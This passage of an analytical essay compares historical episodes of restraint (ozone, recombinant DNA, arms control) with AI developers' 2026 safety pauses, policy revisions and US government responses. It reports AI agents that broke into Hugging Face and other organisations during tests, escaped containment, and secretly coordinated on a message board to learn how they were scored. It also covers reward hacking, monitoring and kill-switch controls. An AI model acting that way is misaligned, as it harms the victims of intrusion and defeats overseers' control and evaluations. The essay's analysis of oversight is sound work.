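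The recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The latest full scientific assessment dates from 2022, and the next is due at the end of December 2026. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

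The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction about the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the 2026 peak at 10.5 million square miles and attributes the size to unusual winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

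Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, assuming that only 0.5% would escape and that production would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6% escaping. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Some of the substitutes adopted under the treaty are also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

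### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread among people, and he telephoned Berg to urge him to stop. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter.

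*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg's pause gave an opportunity to Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who used DNA that didn't come from viruses. In 1973 they showed that recombinant DNA could multiply inside bacteria, and they later held the patent. Race models predict that a competitor will overtake anyone who pauses alone, as happened here, but Cohen and Boyer also chose less worrying material, so Berg's pause probably did reduce the danger.

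Their success made such experiments easy for many laboratories, and other scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they didn't already have them
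- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

They asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. Their letter is a good model of how to raise an alarm. They wrote that their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", admitted that the pause might mean losing worthwhile research, and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. Some scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

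The pause lasted about seven months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the meeting as a speech act, in which the scientists took responsibility by declaring it in front of witnesses. Declaring a threat is a similar act in securitization theory, but at Asilomar the speakers would also bear the burden of restraint themselves.

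Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended ending the pause for most work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower on leaving. For riskier experiments they would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes would still have to wait.

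The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into formal guidelines in July 1976. It could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, so compliance didn't depend on goodwill alone. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the scientists accepted reform because they expected federal regulation to be more severe.

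The public dispute over recombinant DNA continued after Asilomar. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes roughly five years of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976, and Congress considered several bills but passed none. Meanwhile experience showed that the dangers were much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH loosened its rules.

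It would be unfair to call the pause a mistake for that reason, because nobody had the data in 1974, the delay was short, and the guidelines included a procedure for changing them. But the pause did have a downside for patients. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that safety precautions would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save. Bostrom makes the same argument about a much larger risk.

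The most persistent criticism is that the experts discussed how to do the experiments safely but not whether people should alter human genes, who would profit, or how armies might use the technique. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that Asilomar was about "the means, not the ends". The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, arguing that the new convention already dealt with it. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the secret weapons programme.

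The discussion also left out money. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew of it before the meeting. If the news had come out, the scientists' plan to regulate themselves could have looked like a way to profit sooner. The patent eventually earned about $255 million.

Defenders reply that the meeting worked because its question was narrow. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that it succeeded only because the organisers kept to safety, but adds that a group of scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle the wider issues. An anniversary meeting in 2025 tried the broader approach. About 300 people, including activists and social scientists, discussed topics ranging from weapons to ownership and published 27 statements,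 each needing support from only about a tenth of the participants. That meeting isn't a fair test, because it had no single emergency to resolve, but it suggests that breadth makes a binding agreement harder to reach.

A narrow technical question may be the right place to start if people can act on the answer quickly and someone else takes up the remaining questions. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut is less hopeful. In a 2025 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to public distrust later.

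Asilomar may also be hard to repeat among companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares it with Amodei's appeal and observes that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may. Events after 1975 support this. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules once the race to clone insulin began. The virologist Michael Imperiale also told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, which made it easier to control.

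### What restraint required

None of these sacrifices threatened the survival or the main business of those who made them. By contrast, the Baruch plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb and the United States to give it up. Alarm seems to have worked best when it only had to overcome reluctance to make a moderate sacrifice. But restraint followed in all these cases, so they can't show how often people refused sacrifices of that size.

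Verification mattered more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol restricted activities that leave traces in the air, which other countries can measure without permission. A biological weapons plant leaves almost no such traces. AI training falls somewhere in between, since satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing.

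| | Agreement among rivals | Price of restraint | Substitutes | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test ban** | Both superpowers and Britain, but not France or China | Low, since weapons development continued | Underground tests | From a distance | Held, apart from underground leaks |
| **Biological weapons** | Broad on paper | Low for the United States | Nuclear weapons, for states that had them | None | Soviet Union cheated, but the treaty survives |
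| **Ozone layer** | Eventually universal | Small compared with the benefits | Available within years | Measurements of the air | Strong, with recovery expected over decades |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Informal, in a small profession | About seven months' delay for some experiments | Safer bacteria and laboratories | Colleagues and funders | Pause ended as planned, and rules later loosened |

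## What AI developers have given up for safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Biologists had complied with a similar request in 1974, but no leading AI developer complied with this one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted some of their training for safety reasons. The interruptions lasted weeks, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety researchers could use an extra year or two.

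### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make biological weapons, and not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other leading developers later adopted similar policies. These policies were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own.

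Anthropic had also promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time any model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that it hadn't published the detailed warning signs promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy described the capabilities that would call for level four. The lapse was fairly minor, since the model did get stricter safeguards, but Anthropic had changed the promise only seven months before it would have had to keep it.

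A much more important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if safety measures fell behind, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). The old policy had required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. In the new policy, Anthropic says that the danger to society depends on all developers together, which it calls a collective action problem. The policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks each level of capability calls for separately from those the company plans to adopt itself.

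The race models lend some support to this reasoning, because a pause by one developer alone often achieves little in them. But the company that decided the promise was a mistake would also have borne the burden of keeping it.

### Holding back Mythos

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's biggest sacrifice of 2026 was holding back its Mythos model from February to June, before the summer's incidents. He wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the general public, but an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day.

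Four months is nearly three times as long as the six-week delay that made headlines in November. Anyone could see that Mythos wasn't public, but only Anthropic knows when the model was ready and how far ahead it was.

Restricted access has since become part of the company's business. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company released two variants of one model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Those organisations presumably pay for access, so a restricted release costs the company less than withholding a model.

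### The Hugging Face break-in and the summer pauses

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier, and OpenAI later concluded that the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the platform's servers, according to KTVU. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

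Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a case on 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A developer that reports no incidents may therefore have had some and not disclosed them.

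The break-ins prompted the staff statement on pacing, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Endorsing it required no sacrifice, but both companies also stopped some training that summer. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes finds unintended ways to earn it, such as cheating on a test or attacking another computer. Both companies traced their incidents partly to this kind of training. OpenAI also built monitoring tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time.

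Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 1 September. After the July incidents, it stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by September, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them or install better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each product team stopped developing new features until it met set security criteria. Those criteria are a clearer end condition than most, although Anthropic itself decided when a team had met them. Nolan dates the transfers from April, so the July incidents can't explain all of them.

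Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment again. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August pause had given OpenAI more time, but the company hadn't fixed its containment by the end of it.

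On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried. By early December the public was using a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei has given different reasons at different times for not slowing down. In his September essay, he says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *On The Adolescence of Technology* summarises his objection in January 2026 as being that others would go ahead regardless. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that he also thought democracies had to outpace autocracies.

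By June Amodei was asking for binding rules that would put frontier models through technical testing, as aircraft are tested under the Federal Aviation Administration. That month Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recommended that the world preserve the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Preserving the option doesn't commit anyone to using it, so Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) overstates the recommendation when it describes it as a call on the major laboratories to slow down or pause.

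On 12 September Amodei wrote that developers had to slow down, and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He told CBS that he hadn't fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

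These reasons answer his objection to the 2023 letter, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers could use the extra time to study. They don't answer his January objection, because a faster and more dangerous race gives rivals no new motive to stop. To restrain rivals, he relies on agreements among companies in democratic countries, export controls, and whatever governments can negotiate with China. He now supports slowing down but still rejects a pause. The six weeks that Anthropic later gave up are between 6% and 12% of the year or two he said would greatly reduce the risk.

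Shortly before Amodei's September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The State of AI, he had joined the company that year because of its reputation for safety, and he said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the resignation made safety a mainstream concern and so prepared the public for Amodei's essay. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but it isn't one of the two reasons he gave, and he had already been calling for binding rules since June.

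Dario Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay the same day, but only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a commitment on his company's behalf. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give outside evaluators the same access that Anthropic was offering. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would not limit recursive self-improvement.

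### Coordination or cartel

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say rivals have no right under antitrust law to agree that competing is too dangerous, CBS News reports. The companies didn't immediately respond.

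The plaintiffs took their evidence from the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei had written that some coordination would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei had also written that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislators were still drafting laws (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

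American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors but lets each company decide on its own to slow down. Praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the companies hadn't named a speed limit or a date. Altman's remark about not waiting is harder for the defence to explain. The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if self-serving deals between profit-making companies control safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

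Even if the suit fails, it gives a cautious company a legal reason to slow down alone. Anthropic had called this kind of restraint ineffective in its revised policy, and it is the hardest kind to sustain in race models. Everything Amodei announced in November was either a step Anthropic would take by itself or one he wanted a law to require.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic first disclosed its training delay to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. American companies file this document before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a new base model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. It warned that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

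On 30 November Amodei told everyone else that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January. He gave better alignment as a second purpose and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, WSOC-TV reports. He also announced the 14-day rule, under which staff may not immediately use a new frontier model to improve its successor. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company was also holding back the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

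Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what it would cost the company to delay a new model by six weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. The company would lose only the extra sales that the new model would have brought. If the model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion, plus whatever the lost lead is worth. A year's delay would be far harder to afford. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing and other commitments in the year to September 2027, Observer reports, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the machines.

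Amodei and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, so shareholders couldn't easily force the company to hurry or to slow down.

The measures of 2026 differ most in how they end and in what an outsider can see:

| Measure | Trigger | Length and end condition | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
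| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February | Danger of public access | Four months, ended by Anthropic | Sales and part of its lead | The lack of public access, but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Training time | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments, summer | Break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks, longer where review was unfinished | Training time and new product features | Anthropic's own account, with a METR review promised |
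| OpenAI pauses training of its top models, 20 September | Second escape | 11 days | Training time | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers' concerns | A later version was public by December | Sales | The halted rollout |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, after 12 September | Need to verify promises | Ongoing | Secrecy | What the evaluators publish |
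| Anthropic delays initial training, November | No incident | At least six weeks, until Anthropic is satisfied | Part of its lead | Very little, since only Anthropic knew the original date |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule, November | Recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Speed on the next model | Very little, since nobody has promised to publish a log |

### The critics and the replies

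The blog Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against the November announcement, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that the company decides when its own security is good enough. The blog still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a securities filing carries legal risk. The filing also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay to please its new shareholders, since the company disclosed the delay as a business risk more than three weeks before its shares began trading.

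An embedded evaluator could settle most of the argument by confirming both dates, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The blogger Zvi, cited earlier as thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but regrets the limits on the evaluators' access.

The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the wait. Tech Trenches criticizes Amodei by citing his own essay, which warns against treating self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he presents the 14-day wait as an experiment. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the experiment proves little until someone outside Anthropic can check it.

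Critics also point to Anthropic's product releases. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Amodei's reply, in his September essay, is that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The releases are therefore consistent with his proposal, but almost any release would be, because he has never said what pace would be too fast.

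The 15.9% jump in Anthropic's share price is weaker evidence of a publicity stunt than it looks, because nobody can tell how much of it came from the essay. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy.

The same blog lists several warnings published close to a financing event or a product launch. *When AI builds itself*, for example, appeared three days after Anthropic's confidential filing to sell shares. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned this, and Anthropic raised money and launched products so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have appeared close to one or the other. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions.

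Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed new rules for everyone in it. He also doesn't think the industry should police itself. A leader does benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. Amodei has asked for government testing and limits that would bind Anthropic too, which partly answers the objection. But a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October would have overridden some state safety rules, while Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further. After critics complained, an Anthropic official said the company would change the draft's language.

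In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi criticises the company for doing too little. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The six-week delay is a small exception. He also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In his essays, Amodei describes the same process as a reason for speed limits. These positions could be compatible if Anthropic means to close the loop slowly and under supervision, but investors paid for the growth, and Amodei has told them little about how much of it he would give up.

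Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He means that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. The promise specifies no test result or outside judge, so it is weaker than DuPont's promise about CFCs, which at least depended on evidence that other scientists could produce.

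### Faster despite the delays

METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Their range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and they thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, according to Tech Trenches. The estimate doesn't cover messier work, and METR found the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the central finding.

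Suppose Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year to a six-week delay. At double the old speed, the other 46 weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before, or as 60 weeks did if the speedup were at the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic would therefore still progress faster than it did before the speedup, though more slowly than it would have without the delay. Amodei had warned in September that progress would still seem fast.

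Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The promise it dropped in February might have required it to stop at such a milestone until its safeguards caught up.

### What moved the companies

The timing suggests that developers interrupted training between July and September 2026 mostly because of incidents, since the interruptions came only after models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic had earlier delayed releases because its leaders were worried about what might happen. It withheld its first Claude model, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for an extra week and held back Mythos. Nolan reports that a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher wrote that next time the companies should act before "any absurd loss of control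 events".

The November delay doesn't fit this pattern, since no incident triggered it. Argument may have had more influence on that decision, but self-interest may have too. The delay was mainly meant to stop thieves from copying the model, which is also Anthropic's most valuable asset, so even a company indifferent to extinction would have had some reason to do the same.

Staff have influence out of proportion to their numbers because they can leave. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers objected. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, a company that believes safety attracts talent has a commercial reason to adopt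 safety practices. Coxon's resignation also showed Anthropic and the other companies what a disappointed recruit could do.

Legal liability is harder to assess. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic, because it set the company apart from its competitors, but that managers can be liable for statements in a prospectus. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. However, companies commonly list many risks before selling shares, so the mention is weak evidence of what the managers really expect.

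The filing is more useful for checking whether Anthropic exaggerates. If Anthropic's essays exaggerated the danger, its more guarded documents should sound calmer, and Zvi does find that Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing. But a company selling shares has an obvious motive to do that. METR also concluded in November that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work, so on that point, at least, Anthropic made the situation look less alarming than it was.

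## How governments have responded to warnings about AI

A developer can delay its own model, but only governments can bind its competitors or negotiate with other countries. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both refused to slow AI development. President Trump called the danger a hoax, while China's president, Xi Jinping, had been warning about loss of control since June. In the race models, governments that disagree about the threat can still both refuse to slow down if each expects the other to carry on.

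### Washington's first answers

Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, responded that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be "American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The preference makes sense if the robots obey the government that built them, but not if people have lost control of them, which was Coxon's worry.

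Cruz had a better argument, which El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports more fully. He put the American lead at about six months. If the government shut the industry down, he said, China would catch up in that time and then pull far ahead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. This is a serious objection to a shutdown of six months or more, but a much weaker one to a six-week delay. Cruz himself said there had to be a balance.

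House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American". Two days later he ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Later that month he called opposition to new data centres a "Chinese psyop" (psychological operation). Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* compares this claim with the evidence. In August the social network X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted material relevant to the debate over AI and energy. So few accounts are very unlikely to be the reason that 60% of Americans said in a Pew survey that they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their community.

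The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump dismissed the danger in a post on 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". People seldom ask for rules that would ruin them, so if Trump was right about the cost, the executives' request for regulation was a reason to take their warnings more seriously. Trump's complaint also conflicts with the view of his former adviser David Sacks, who thought the rules would protect the leading companies.

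In another post that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). The June shutdown of two of Anthropic's models supports his claim about government power. But when that power depends on one person's judgment, developers have no standard to meet in advance.

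### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
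- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies would pay for the audits and give up some secrecy, but none of the four layers requires them to delay a model.

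The accord was still a change for the administration. Its officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI. Sacks, who attended the signing, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". But the government had already begun to accept voluntary checks. In June Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

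The coming midterm elections probably did more than the warnings to produce the accord. Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, 55% of Americans supported slowing AI development. Trump gave no sign of believing the warnings about extinction, so he seems to have been responding to public alarm.

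The accord also survived the elections. On 3 December officials met six of the companies and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, but they can't check Anthropic's 14-day rule.

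Trump still opposed binding rules. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes his next remark as opposing "robust" regulation, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* gives the word as "globalist". The second version would leave more room for American laws, but in both he added that he wouldn't allow anything that would control or stifle the technology.

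By December, the administration accepted outside checks that companies adopt voluntarily, but it still rejected a slowdown. In October, Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed measures that would bind companies, but none of the main bills had become law by early December. Three of them would let the government stop or suspend AI development or use:

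| Bill and main sponsors | What it would do | What companies would give up | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new regulator has set safety rules | Progress on new models for an unknown time | Announced on 3 September, but not formally introduced by 16 September |
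| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Make companies keep a way to stop their systems, and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Little until an order comes | In a House committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require outside reviews and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secrecy and some control over development | Under revision in November |

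The Sanders–Casar bill would require by far the largest sacrifice. TheWrap described it as introduced, but WLRN's later article, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), lists it among bills that sponsors had only announced. Its pause would end when a condition is met but has no deadline, so a slow regulator could extend it for years. Its permanent ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition needs more work, since some models already match skilled people on many tasks.

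The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the bill a "profound mistake". It argued that China wouldn't stop just because the United States did, and that an American pause would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. The first point is the usual problem with pausing alone. The second is too strong, because American developers have the most capable models, and a pause would remove the danger from those models until someone else caught up.

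The sponsors don't want the United States to act alone for long. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an AI treaty, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had done on nuclear arms, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*. Representative Greg Casar argued that adopting limits first would be the best way to show that America was serious about a deal. A first step that involves sacrifice is more convincing than a speech, but in a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't give the rival a reason to follow.

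Congressman Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to make sure there is always some way to stop their AI systems. Trump gave the same assurance in September when an interviewer asked him about killer robots. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them the year before. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

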